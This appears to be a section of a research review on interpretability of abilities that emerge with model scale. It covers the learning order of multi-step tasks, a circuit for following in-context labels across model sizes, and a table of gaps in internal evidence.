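### Reasoning in several steps

Multi-step reasoning has received much less internal study. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Some tasks combine simpler ones in sequence, such as turning "write" into "writing" and then putting it in capitals. They dated each skill by the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed level.

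The models learned copying first, then simple operations on text, and only later multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning. They usually learned chained tasks after the component tasks. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This average is reported for 45 pairs of models, although nine models make only 36 pairs. The order was consistent only when the same accuracy level was used for every task. When a skill was dated by the point at which a model reached some fraction of its own best score, the agreement disappeared.

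Barak's conjunction argument predicts that a model will pass tests of individual steps before it passes a test that chains them, even without any new mechanism. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, independently, it gets both right about 72 per cent of the time. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, it passes each step but fails the chain.

Liu and colleagues' internal evidence comes from function vectors, which average a model's internal values over prompts for one task. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, and this relationship predicted most of the variation in the curves of chained tasks left out of the fit. This suggests that related tasks share mechanisms. But they computed the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the vectors cannot show what a model was doing before it acquired a skill.

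### Following labels that contradict their meaning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) makes the most direct internal comparison across a claimed jump in size. It studies how models learn invented labels from a prompt. If a prompt contains a dozen example sentences, with complaints labeled "bar" and compliments labeled "foo", a model can label a new complaint "bar" without any change to its weights.

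In three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Gao and Gao found the same division of labour:

- Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label.
- About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the matching label.
- About two dozen other heads push against the most recent label, which corrects a bias towards repeating it.

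They established these roles by ablation and by patching between prompts that differ in one sentence or label. No single head directly changes the answer's log-probability by more than 0.2, so it takes at least seven heads together to give the right label a lead of 1.3.

In 2023 another group, including Wei, reported that only large models follow a prompt whose labels contradict their ordinary meaning, such as one that labels complaints "positive". Gao and Gao looked for their own circuit in four sizes of one model family, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and found the same types of parts at each size. In the larger models, the heads that push against labels had more control over the influence of word meaning, and models with more of this control did better on contradictory labels.

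The ability to follow prompt labels that contradict their ordinary meaning seems to come from existing parts changing strength. A model's choice between the prompt's label and the ordinary meaning can flip when the balance between them passes zero, even if that balance shifts smoothly with model size. The evidence for this explanation is still a correlation across four models, and almost anything that grows with size would be correlated across them. A more direct test would be to strengthen the attention heads that favor the prompt's label in the smallest model and check whether it then follows contradictory labels.

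### What researchers have and have not examined

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. For abilities on the usual list, the gap is already wide:

| Ability | Internal evidence | Does it cover the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit arithmetic | Neurons traced in models of 7 to 8 billion weights; *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | No, it starts once the model can add |
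| Following contradictory labels | Same parts at four sizes; Gao and Gao | Partly, up to 8 billion weights |
| Reasoning in several steps | Function vectors up to 13 billion weights; Liu and colleagues | No |
| Phonetic transcription | None found | No |
| Benefit from writing out reasoning first | None found | No |

A search for recent work found no comparison of model internals at the sizes where the GPT-3 and LaMDA models jumped in arithmetic. The main obstacle is that outside researchers cannot look inside most such models, and the open model families with many saved checkpoints mostly stop at around 13 billion weights.

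A good experiment would compare two sizes of model from one open family, one that fails a task and one that succeeds, with several random seeds of each. Researchers would identify the mechanism in the larger model, then look for heads or neurons with the same function in the smaller one and scale up their contribution. If the smaller model then solved the task, the mechanism was already present but too weak to produce the ability. If the smaller model had no such components, researchers could train it longer to see whether the mechanism forms late or never forms at that size.
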